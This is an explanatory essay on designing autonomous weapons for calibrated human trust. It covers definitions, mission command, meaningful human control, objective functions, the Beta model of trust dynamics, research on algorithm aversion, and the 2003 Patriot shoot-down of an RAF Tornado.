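# Trust, Commanders' Needs and Legal Limits in the Design of Autonomous Weapons

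## Autonomous weapons, command and trust: the background

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select targets and use force against them without further action by an operator. A commander who uses one has to decide how far to rely on it, often in a hurry and with other people's lives at stake. Some commanders stop using a system after a single error even though it is still their best option, while others keep relying on it in conditions it cannot handle. Both failures often begin in design, when engineers build to a fixed specification even though the commander's priorities change by the hour.

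Armed forces have used weapons with some autonomy for decades. The American Patriot missile system and the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, both from the 1980s, can fire at incoming threats faster than any human, as Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn recount in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026). Offensive use is newer and harder to confirm. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, an armed drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) found no reports that the United States had fielded an offensive autonomous weapon, and no official statement that it had not.

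The American armed forces are now reorganising around such machines. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Congress must authorise it, and a Pentagon memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) sets a target of 1 October 2027 for a first operating capability.

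### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most discussions start from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most commonly cited definition. It depends on who selects the target, not on the weapon's intelligence, so a purely mechanical device could qualify. The definition also includes a weapon that fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it.

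A remotely controlled aircraft is not autonomous, however far away the pilot sits, because the pilot picks the target and gives the order to attack over a data link. A semi-autonomous weapon falls between remotely controlled and autonomous weapons. It engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, though it may steer itself to them.

Decision-support software only ranks options or flags something on a screen, and a person decides whether to act. Horowitz and Kahn exclude it from the category of autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, would instead treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The distinction matters less for trust than for regulation, because a commander can also rely too heavily on recommendations. However, advice does give someone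 a chance to catch an error before it has effects.

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the directive's definition is broad enough to include missile interceptors and even landmines, although a separate clause excludes mines from the policy. The United Kingdom once used a much narrower definition. Its 2017 doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a requirement so strict that the Ministry of Defence could declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that a political aim shaped the wording, which the ministry has since softened.

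The article in Just Security questions the boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The directive does not specify how narrow a "specific target group" must be. If an operator approves a group and it scatters before the weapon arrives, the article finds it unclear whether the approval still covers each member, and who would be responsible if the attack then broke the law.

An engineer cannot tell whether a weapon is autonomous just by inspecting its hardware. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage. By that account, the drone could be an autonomous weapon but is semi-autonomous in practice. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* likewise objects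 to the official categories because many existing weapons fit more than one, depending on the mode in which they operate.

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people should ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. That question is also more useful to a designer, because variable autonomy lets a commander raise or lower how much the machine may decide by itself during a mission, and a yes-or-no label cannot describe those changes.

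The wording may change, because President Trump ordered the department in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, although Lundgren and Wood still quoted the 2023 text in November.

### Command, control and intent

Soldiers distinguish command from control. In the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues use, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and the commander's job is to decide and lead. Control is a narrower authority over part of what subordinate units do to carry out orders. For example, an officer exercises command by deciding that a valley must be empty by nightfall, and control by telling each truck when to leave.

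In mission command, the leader says what is to be achieved and subordinates decide how. The approach goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army and is now NATO's overarching philosophy of command, though Western armies differ a good deal in how far they practise it. Mission command depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state, which guides subordinates in situations their orders don't cover.

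Suppose a river is rising and a battalion has to evacuate a village on its bank. The commander's intent might be three lines: nobody should be on the low ground when the water comes; the battalion will take people out by road; and by six o'clock everyone should be at the school on the hill, with their names on a list. At four the road floods and the radio fails. A lieutenant who was only ordered to drive trucks along that road can no longer carry out the order, but one who knows the intent goes and finds boats.

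This works partly because the lieutenant also knows much that the commander never said, such as that leaving one slow family behind is not an acceptable way to meet the deadline. A machine has only what its engineers put in and what it has learned from data. Hepworth and colleagues asked whether a machine could meet each principle of mission command. For several, they answered "Yes and No", depending on the machine's role and the people around it.

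### Trust, reliance and calibration

Mission command needs trust between commander and subordinate, and the Australian doctrine ties that trust to competence at the task in hand. Research on machines arrived at something similar. John Lee and Katrina See, in a review of trust in automation from 2004, defined trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. (The agent may be a person or a machine.)

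The last two conditions matter because people do not need trust when the outcome is certain, and their trust is not really tested when they have nothing to lose. This is a reason for some caution about experiments in which participants lose a few points in a game for a wrong choice.

Reliance is how a person acts towards a system, whether by following it, checking it or switching it off, and it can easily differ from how much they trust it. For example, one officer may distrust an automatic flood-warning system but follow it because nobody else is watching the river. Another may trust it and still send a soldier to look because regulations require a second source. Anyone who judged the officers' trust from a log of who followed which warning would be wrong about both.

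Calibrated trust matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. Suppose a flood-warning system's sensors detect 95 in 100 floods in summer but only 60 in 100 when there is ice on the river. An officer who takes the absence of a warning in January as proof of safety trusts the system too much, while one who switches it off in June because it missed a flood in January trusts it too little. The right level of trust changes with the season even though the machine stays the same, so designers should aim for calibrated trust rather than simply more trust. The same applies to trust repair, the general name for anything done after an error to restore trust, such as an explanation, an apology or a cut in the system's authority. An apology makes matters worse if it leads the officer to rely on iced-up sensors again.

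### Objectives, constraints and alignment

A machine that chooses between actions needs some way to rank them. Engineers supply an objective function, a formula that gives every possible action a score, and the machine takes the action with the highest one. (Where the machine learns from the scores, the usual name is reward function.)

Imagine an unmanned vehicle that carries wounded people to a field hospital. Its designers want the trip to be short and they want it to be smooth, and these goals compete. Let $t$ be the minutes a route takes and $b$ the number of severe jolts on it. A simple objective function is

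$S = -t - wb$

where the weight $w$ is a rate of exchange: how many extra minutes are worth accepting to avoid one jolt. A hill track takes 20 minutes with 12 jolts. The paved road takes 35 minutes with 2. If $w$ is 1, the track scores −32 and the road −37, and the vehicle takes the track. If $w$ is 2, the scores are −44 and −39, and it takes the road. The choice flips at $w = 1.5$.

A third route takes 12 minutes and has no jolts, but it crosses a bridge that cannot bear the vehicle's weight. This route scores best on the formula whatever the value of $w$. The remedy is a constraint, a condition that an action must meet before it is scored. A finite penalty is not enough, because a good enough score elsewhere can always outweigh it. With a 30-point penalty and $w$ at 2, the bridge route scores −42 and loses to the road. But if somebody later raises $w$ to 4 out of concern for the patients,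 the road drops to −43, the bridge stays at −42, and the vehicle drives onto the bridge.

Alignment is agreement between what the machine's objective function favours and what the responsible people want. Suppose the engineers fixed $w$ at 1. At two o'clock the patient is bleeding badly, the surgeon wants speed above all, and the vehicle takes the track. At three the patient has a spinal injury, and the vehicle takes the track again, although this is no longer what the surgeon wants. A test engineer would find that the vehicle was working properly and met its specification on both trips, but on the second it was out of alignment with the surgeon. The surgeon will probably, and justifiably, trust it less from then on.

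The surgeon could set the weight $w$ with a dial, or the machine could estimate it from routes that surgeons have chosen in the past. The second approach is called inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's objective function from their choices.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and scholars who want limits on autonomous weapons have often called for meaningful human control, which requires people to keep effective control of the use of force and responsibility for it. People disagree about how much control is meaningful. In *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues cite two advisory councils to the Dutch government, which found no internationally agreed definition beyond the demand that human judgement always play a part.

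The version of meaningful human control most usable for a designer comes from two philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who set out two necessary conditions in 2018. The first, tracking, requires that the system be able to respond to the relevant reasons, above all the moral ones, of the people who deploy it. The hospital vehicle with its fixed weight fails this condition because it cannot respond to a spinal injury, which is an excellent reason to go slowly. A stop button helps only if the person holding it knows who is on board and which way the vehicle is about to turn.

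The second condition, tracing, requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and use. On the philosophers' account, that person must understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its effects. Heijnen and colleagues give an invented case in which remotely activated guns protect the gate of a base. The military organisation decided to use them, the base commander authorised them within a marked zone, and a guard gives the order to fire. If the guns hurt a bystander because the guard misjudged a vehicle, the injury is traced first to the guard. If the bystander was one of the base's own staff, who can't be kept out of the zone completely because the urban site is cramped, it is traced to the commander who accepted that risk. Tracing can fail even when a person can be identified at every step, because a guard who has a second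 or two to decide and no way of knowing how reliable the display is hardly meets the philosophers' test of understanding.

Governments have moved away from the term "meaningful human control". A United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has replaced it with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", as Hepworth and colleagues note. The new phrase appears in the group's December 2025 draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026). By August 2026 the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, was describing the requirement in the newest draft simply as "human judgement and control".

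The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, and its chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the report requires control and human judgement. States agreed on less than this suggests. At the same meeting, Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control, and Turkey said it understood the text not to require constant, direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript. Hepworth and colleagues think control is the wrong requirement as machines grow more autonomous, and propose "meaningful human command" instead.

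### The commander, the engineer and the legal adviser

The commander is responsible for the decision to use a system at a given place and time, and for its consequences. A Pentagon statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026) assigned responsibility to the operator and the chain of command, not the software. Directive 3000.09 supports this view by requiring designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

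The engineer answers for whether the machine does what its specification describes, and for telling its users plainly where it stops working.

The legal adviser is accountable for the advice given to the commander, who makes the decision. Before a new weapon is used, the adviser contributes to the weapons review, in which a state checks whether the weapon could lawfully be used at all. During operations, the adviser helps the commander apply the law and the rules of engagement, which are orders stating when, where and how force may be used. These rules are often more restrictive than the law requires.

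None of these three is obviously responsible for the weight in the hospital vehicle's formula. An engineer set it to 1 because the software required a value. The legal adviser had no reason to review it because both the track and the road are lawful. The commander may not know it exists until the vehicle takes a patient with a broken back up the hill.

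## Predicting how far trust falls after an error

The surgeon lost trust in the hospital vehicle because of a clash of priorities, but in other cases the cause will be a fault. In both cases, the designer needs to know roughly how far trust will fall and how many good trips will restore it. A simple formula predicts both, and its predictions can be compared with more than thirty years of experiments.

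### Reasonable revision and bias

Some of the fall in trust after an error is ordinary learning. Suppose four of the five forecasts an officer has seen from a flood-warning system were right, so the officer estimates its reliability at 80%. If the sixth forecast is wrong, the estimate drops to 67% (four out of six), and if it is right, the estimate rises to 83% (five out of six). The officer counts both outcomes equally, but the error changes the estimate by 13 percentage points and the success by only 3, because the officer already expected the forecast to be right.

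A person is biased against a machine when they give its error more weight than it deserves as evidence. The clearest sign is that they abandon the machine for an alternative they have seen do worse. Otherwise, bias is hard to prove, because there can be good reasons to count errors heavily. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) lists doubt about whether algorithms learn from mistakes, along with inflated initial expectations, among the possible reasons why people rely on them less after an error. That doubt is justified for software that nobody has changed, which will tend to repeat its mistake when the same conditions return, whereas a lieutenant who misjudged a road will probably be more careful next time.

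### Guo and Yang's model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, wanted to estimate a person's trust during a task without constantly interrupting them with questionnaires. They sought a formula that would reproduce three patterns from earlier experiments: trust at one moment depends heavily on trust the moment before, failures usually change trust more than successes do, and trust stabilizes as a person keeps using the same machine.

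Their model keeps two running totals for each person: $a$, the evidence in the machine's favour, and $b$, the evidence against it. Trust is a number between 0 and 1:

$T = \frac{a}{a+b}$

A success adds $w_s$ to $a$, and a failure adds $w_f$ to $b$. The model is called the "Beta model" because it represents trust by a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on $a$ and $b$. $T$ is the mean of that curve. The starting totals of $a$ and $b$ represent the attitude a person brings to the first task. The model therefore describes each person with four numbers, the two starting totals and the two weights.

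Guo and Yang use $w_s = 20$ and $w_f = 50$ as an illustration. With these values, a person with $a = 80$ and $b = 20$ starts with trust of 80/100, or 0.80. One failure raises $b$ to 70 and lowers trust to 80/150, or 0.53. A success would instead have raised $a$ to 100 and trust to 100/120, or 0.83.

Trust returns to 0.80 when $a$ is again four times $b$. Since $b$ is now 70, $a$ has to rise by 200 to reach 280, which takes ten successes at 20 each. The early successes raise trust the most. The first five bring it to 0.72, and the tenth adds only about 0.01.

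The same reasoning gives a general rule. After one failure and $k$ successes, the ratio of the totals is $(a + kw_s)/(b + w_f)$. Trust is back where it started when this equals the old ratio $a/b$, and solving for $k$ gives

$k = \frac{a}{b} \times \frac{w_f}{w_s}$

The factor $a/b$ is the odds the person gave the machine before it failed, which is 4 when trust is 0.80. The factor $w_f/w_s$ is the weight they put on a failure relative to a success, here 2.5. A machine trusted at 0.95 has odds of 19 and needs 48 successes to make up for one failure, so the more a machine was trusted, the more successes it needs to recover.

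If both weights are 20, the person counts failures and successes equally. Trust still falls from 0.80 to 0.67, and recovery still takes four successes. Half of the original 27-point fall therefore comes from the same arithmetic as in the officer's six forecasts. The other half comes from the extra weight on failures, and only that half could reflect prejudice.

With long experience, trust falls less after an error but takes just as many successes to recover. Somebody with $a = 800$ and $b = 200$ also starts at 0.80, but one failure lowers their trust only to 0.76, and they still need ten successes to return to 0.80.

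The model also predicts where trust will settle. At 90% reliability, a hundred tasks bring ninety successes, which add 1,800 to $a$, and ten failures, which add 500 to $b$. Over a long run the starting totals stop mattering and trust approaches 1,800/2,300, or 0.78. In general, for reliability $r$, it approaches

$\frac{r w_s}{r w_s + (1-r) w_f}$

Trust settles below the machine's reliability because each failure counts two and a half times as much as a success. With equal weights, trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time would settle at 0.90. With the unequal weights, the gap widens as machines get worse, and trust settles at 0.62 for a machine that is right 80% of the time and at 0.48 for one that is right 70% of the time. A trust rating is an attitude rather than an estimate of a success rate, so the gap does not prove that the person trusts the machine too little. Somebody who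 stands to lose a lot from each failure may have reason to rate the machine lower.

### The data behind the model

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an earlier experiment with 39 people, whose average age was about 24. Each participant steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' camera images for threats. They could see only one display at a time, so they had to decide when to look away from the steering and check an image. The drones gave automatic alerts that were right 70, 80 or 90% of the time. After each of 100 trials, the participants rated their trust.

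To test the model on new people, Guo and Yang left out one participant at a time and learned typical values from the other 38. They then gave the model the left-out person's trust ratings from the first ten trials and one rating in every ten after that. Its predictions had an average error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, but Guo and Yang had simplified both to use only the machine's record of success and failure, so the originals might have done better. The new model's error fell to 0.059 with a rating on every second trial and rose to 0.085 with one on every twenty-fifth.

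For most participants, the weight on failures was larger than the weight on successes, as the earlier experiments had suggested. But the average hides some people whom the model does not describe. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types:

- **Bayesian decision makers** raised and lowered their trust roughly as the formula predicts and settled down over time.
- **Oscillators** swung up and down so much that the formula could not follow them.
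- **Disbelievers** reported very low trust almost throughout, whatever the drones did. Guo and Yang noticed four participants of this kind.

The rule about ten successes doesn't help with a disbeliever. A longer record of good performance may not change such a commander's trust at all, and a designer who looks only at average trust across users won't discover this.

### Faults, noticed errors and explanations

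Evidence that failures move trust more than successes goes back to an experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe the design in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Participants could run two pumps and a heater by hand or leave any of them to an automatic controller. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and a pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Their trust, rated on a ten-point scale, rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped steeply after each fault.

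In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation on the same kind of plant, Lee (1992) reports that the effect of a fault was spread over several trials. The Beta model puts the whole fall in trust into the trial where the failure happens, so it may underestimate trust in the first minutes after an error and overestimate it in the next few. Lee also found that people's use of the automation depended on their trust combined with their self-confidence, meaning how well they thought they could control the plant by hand. A model with trust, self-confidence and each person's individual bias accounted for 61 to 87% of the variation in their use of the automatic controllers. Someone whose trust has dropped to 0.53 may therefore keep using a machine if they expect to do even worse without it.

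Bonnie Muir and Moray published another well-known study of trust in a simulated plant in 1996. *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat it, from 2021, and records it as failed because the patterns in the new data were inconsistent with the original ones. This is a reason not to rely on plant simulations alone, though it does not refute Lee and Moray's result about faults.

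The asymmetry also appears in other tasks. Yang and colleagues showed 75 people a series of pictures and later asked them, 40 times, which of two similar images they had seen. Each participant first chose unaided, then saw a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was right. The aid was correct 70, 80 or 90% of the time. Its failures again changed people's trust more than its successes did. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a robot that delivered materials rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success, then fell to 57.0 after a failure. The fall was almost twice the rise and left trust lower than at the start.

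An error can reduce trust only if somebody notices it. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues showed this in three studies from 2003, in which students searched photographs of terrain for a hidden person with an automated aid. The students at first considered the aid reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even an aid that performed well, unless the researchers had explained why it might go wrong. But the explanation also increased trust and reliance when they were unwarranted.

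For a designer using the Beta model, the right input is therefore the list of failures the commander knows about. The machine's log may contain many more failures, or fewer if the commander regards something as a failure that the specification counts as a success, as with the vehicle and the spinal injury.

### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people abandon a machine for something worse. In five studies of 206 to 1,036 participants each, people forecast either how well business students had done on their course or how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts. In four of the studies, participants first saw the model's results, their own (or another person's), both or neither. In the fifth, everyone saw both. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts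 or the human ones would determine their bonus.

Human forecasts always had more error than the statistical model's, by 15 to 29% for the students and 90 to 97% for the airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of results, 610 saw the model beat the human, and even they tended to choose it less often than people who had not seen it perform.

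Participants' confidence changed in a similar way. In the first study, people rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 if they had seen no results and 2.49 if they had seen only the model's results. They rated their confidence in their own forecasts at 2.70 if they had seen no results and 2.47 if they had seen only their own results, but this difference was not statistically significant.

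One of the airline studies gave a much weaker result. Confidence in the model hardly differed between the groups, and the effect on choice was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model perform better. Dietvorst and colleagues found a clear effect when they repeated the study with 1,036 people, which they did partly because they had seen weak results in similar earlier work.

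Only part of this is bias. The model's forecasts for the students missed by about 23 percentile points on average. People who had only read that "thoughtful analysts" had built it probably expected better, so it was reasonable for them to lose confidence once they saw the results, but not to bet on the worse forecaster. Most people who were equally confident in both still bet on the human, which suggests that a machine has to look clearly better before people choose it.

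The participants had to commit to one forecaster in advance and could not check individual forecasts before accepting them. But a commander who has lost some confidence in a flood-warning system can often send somebody to look at the river, and so may keep using the system where these participants would have dropped it.

People often cite the paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, object that it concerns what happens after people see an algorithm err, not how often they use algorithms in general. They argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. The two findings are compatible, because people may favour a machine at first and turn against it when it makes a mistake. Researchers also define algorithm aversion differently. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying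 gravity*, some use the term only if the algorithm is recognisably the best option, while others include any basic disapproval of an algorithm, even if it might be superior. An officer who refuses an untested system would be averse only in the broad sense, and the refusal might be justified.

### The expectation of perfect automation

One common explanation for algorithm aversion is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, which psychologists call the perfect automation schema. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes people with this expectation as treating a machine's error as a sign that the machine is fundamentally unfit, while attributing a human's error to circumstances. If that is right, a machine should lose more trust than a human who makes the same mistake.

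The US Air Force Research Laboratory tested this with 953 people online and 204 in person (Alarcon, 2021, *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*). Participants lent money to a partner, either a human or a robot, who then ran through a virtual maze collecting boxes to earn a return. The partner behaved well in the first two rounds and badly in the third and fourth. In one version, it bumped into buildings and earned too little. In another, it performed well but kept money it had promised to return, and in another, it mainly collected boxes that only benefited itself. The participant got back half of the loan in each case, so only the apparent reason for the loss differed.

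The results depended on the setting. In person, the robot's trustworthiness ratings fell further than the human's after poor performance and after selfish collecting, but there was no difference after a broken promise. Online, the human's overall ratings fell further than the robot's. Although participants in the laboratory rated the robot more harshly, they did not cut the money they risked on it by more than they did for a human. Alarcon's conclusion that people are biased against robot partners therefore seems too strong, at least for how people act rather than how they answer a questionnaire.

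The schema received some support. Among people with a robot partner, those more inclined to all-or-nothing thinking about automation saw the robot as markedly less well-meaning after it let them down. The expectation of perfection may therefore be less a general human trait than one that varies between commanders, and a designer could ask about it beforehand.

A more recent experiment contradicts the prediction. In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis at Delft, Ching Guo (2026) had 40 people build figures from blocks while following spoken instructions from either a human or a humanlike robot. In the second of three rounds, the teammate gave a deliberately wrong instruction. Trust in the human fell by an estimated 1.29 points, compared with 0.34 points for the robot.

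Trust in the robot fell less partly because it started lower. Average trust fell from 5.94 to 4.63 for the human and from 4.75 to 4.42 for the robot. The Beta model also predicts a smaller drop from a lower start, because one failure removes a fixed fraction of existing trust. But trust in the robot also fell by a smaller fraction, so the lower start cannot be the whole explanation. Ratings of competence fell by about the same amount for both teammates, from 6.32 to 4.31 for the human and from 6.19 to 4.39 for the robot. The difference came from other parts of the questionnaire. Participants rated the robot as more benevolent after its mistake than before, perhaps because they had expected so little warmth from a robot.

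The thesis tested 20 people per group in a low-stakes game, so it cannot overturn the earlier work. But together with the Air Force's online result, it makes the perfect automation schema a poor basis for predicting how a particular commander will react. The commander's starting level of trust is probably a better predictor, and it is easy to measure.

### From one drone to the rest of the group

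When one of a dozen identical machines fails, a commander may lose trust in the other eleven as well, which researchers call a pull-down effect. Whether this is reasonable depends on why the machine failed. A fault in software that all twelve run is evidence about every one of them, but a camera cracked by a stone is almost no evidence about the other eleven. The commander often can't tell what the cause was, and the Beta model doesn't help because it keeps totals for a single machine.

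Earlier studies of the effect took place in laboratories. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, describes a later one that put thirteen experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six scenarios while monitoring four drones for errors. One drone was unreliable in four of the scenarios, and all four drones worked perfectly in the other two. The pilots' trust in the reliable drones did not fall significantly when another drone made errors, but the unreliable drone did make them work harder. The researchers also gave some drones different names and suggested that their capabilities differed, to see whether this would help pilots tell them apart, but it made no significant difference.

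Thirteen people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and Joseph Lyons, who led the study, said it needs repeating with other people and in other settings. Still, the study suggests that trained operators can tell machines apart when they can watch each one. A commander who receives only a one-line summary of the group's failure cannot do this.

### What changes the size of the fall

Yang and colleagues found that trust fell further after the same error by the aid when the participant's final answer was wrong than when it was right. Participants were judging the aid partly by the outcome, which psychologists call outcome bias. Trust also tended to fall further if the participant had chosen correctly before seeing the bad advice, though this result was only marginally significant. When the aid was right, trust rose more if the participant's first choice had been wrong.

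This fits with two experiments from 2006, in which Poornima Madhavan and colleagues gave people an automated aid for a visual search. Participants whose aid made mistakes on items that people find easy trusted it less, and overruled it more often on difficult items, where its help was most valuable, than participants whose aid failed only on difficult items. Judging a human assistant this way would make sense, since someone who cannot do the easy cases is unlikely to manage the hard ones. But machines have different weaknesses from people. A river gauge blocked by ice may miss a flood that any soldier on the bank can see, and still forecast tomorrow's water level far better than the soldier.

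Evidence is mixed on whether a warning system's false alarms damage trust more than its misses of real events. Madhavan and colleagues found similar effects for both. In a 2007 experiment, Stephen Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms did more harm overall. False alarms made people less ready to act on an alarm and less willing to rely on the system's silence, while misses seemed to affect only reliance on silence. The Beta model adds the same $w_f$ for either error. A designer who expects an officer to respond to alarms and to relax when there are none would do better to keep a separate trust score for each.

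The timing of an error also matters. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, cite experiments by Munjal Desai and colleagues in which early failures led to much lower trust than late ones. The Beta model captures part of this effect. Suppose the person with $a = 80$ and $b = 20$ sees one failure and twenty successes. If the failure comes first, trust drops to 0.53 and then climbs slowly to 0.87. If it comes last, trust climbs to 0.96 and then drops to 0.87. The person spends much more time at low trust in the first case, but trust ends at the same level in both because the model counts successes and failures without regard to their order. The model therefore cannot represent a lasting first impression.

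In the model, each failure lowers trust less than the last as experience accumulates. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which trust fell most after the first failure, and suggests that people may find it easier to adapt to the same failure again than to a series of different ones. In the study of the delivery robot, however, trust fell by 19.5 points after the first failure and by 20.1 after the second, which was on another task. Trust in a machine that fails in a new way each time may keep falling at the initial rate.

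### Where the model breaks down

The model's most serious omission for military use is the severity of a failure. It adds the same $w_f$ to $b$ whether a truck arrives five minutes late or drives into the river. In a study by Chen and colleagues, a robot cleared a table, and the penalty for a failure was zero for a dropped sealed bottle, 4 points for a spilled can of fish and 9 for a broken wine glass. Participants new to the robot often stopped it from touching the glass, although it could handle everything on the table.

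An obvious remedy is to let the weight depend on the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a late truck has a weight of 20, an injured passenger a weight of 200, and a success still counts 20. From a starting point of 0.80, the late truck lowers trust to 0.67, and recovery takes four successes. The injury lowers it to 0.27, and recovery takes forty. Such weights can't simply be assumed, however, and the evidence on whether severity matters is mixed. Yang and colleagues found that bad outcomes increased the fall, but *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites work by Renier and colleagues in which people quickly lost trust in algorithms after errors, whatever the severity.

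The model also requires a clear verdict of success or failure at the end of each task. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues, 2024) replaces that verdict with a graded score, which updates trust at every step while a robot arm carries a tile. The paper reports more accurate estimates. The robot learned its scoring from the co-worker's own demonstrations of the task, so "good performance" meant something close to what that person expected. A commander watching a six-hour evacuation also forms opinions along the way, and a model that updates only at the end will miss them.

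Guo and Yang list as a limitation their assumption that the machine's ability stays constant. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues examined what happens when it changes. Their participants had to identify the dominant colour in an image, with recommendations from an automated aid whose reliability rose or fell over 300 trials. *Most people don't trust automation and it gets worse*, an account of the research, describes a group whose aid improved from 50% to 100%. Their trust kept falling throughout, even after the aid had become perfect. The Beta model cannot produce this result, because in it trust rises after every success. The account suggests that people may have decided early on that their own judgement was better and stopped paying attention to the recommendations. If so, when an army fields an unfinished system and improves it later, the first users may never notice the improvement.

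The model is based on data from 39 people, mostly young adults, who earned $10 and a bonus of up to $5 for about an hour with a simulation. Missing a threat cost them at most part of the bonus, so the study barely tested trust in Lee and See's sense. The thirteen pilots knew their work far better, but they were also in a simulator.

The direction of the predictions is therefore more reliable than the numbers. Designers can expect one error to lower trust more than one success raises it, and trust in a highly trusted system to take a long time to recover. They should measure the weights with their own users. A short session may be enough, because in Guo and Yang's study, extending the initial session from ten trials to forty reduced the prediction error only from 0.072 to 0.068. The trials would need realistic consequences for failure, because otherwise the weights would only describe how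 officers behave when nothing is at stake.

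## Making the right level of trust a design requirement

A designer who can predict how trust will change still has to choose how much trust to aim for. Officers must trust a machine enough to switch it on, or the army gains nothing from it. But more trust is not always better, since some of the best-documented failures of a highly automated weapon involved crews whom the Army had trained to trust it.

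### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, and the crew's display showed one coming directly at them. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) challenge and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

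The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists the many contributory causes found by the RAF's board of inquiry. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that an aircraft coming down to land could meet them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so the crew did not know that their aircraft was failing to identify itself as friendly. A second, unencrypted IFF code might have identified it, but the missile battery had not loaded that code.

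The Patriot crew also knew very little about the airspace around them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that the machine was acting without the crew. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

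The American investigation was more lenient. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It blamed the aircraft's IFF and found no negligence. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes. The British finding is more useful to a designer because it shows that a crew can follow every procedure and still rely on the machine too much.

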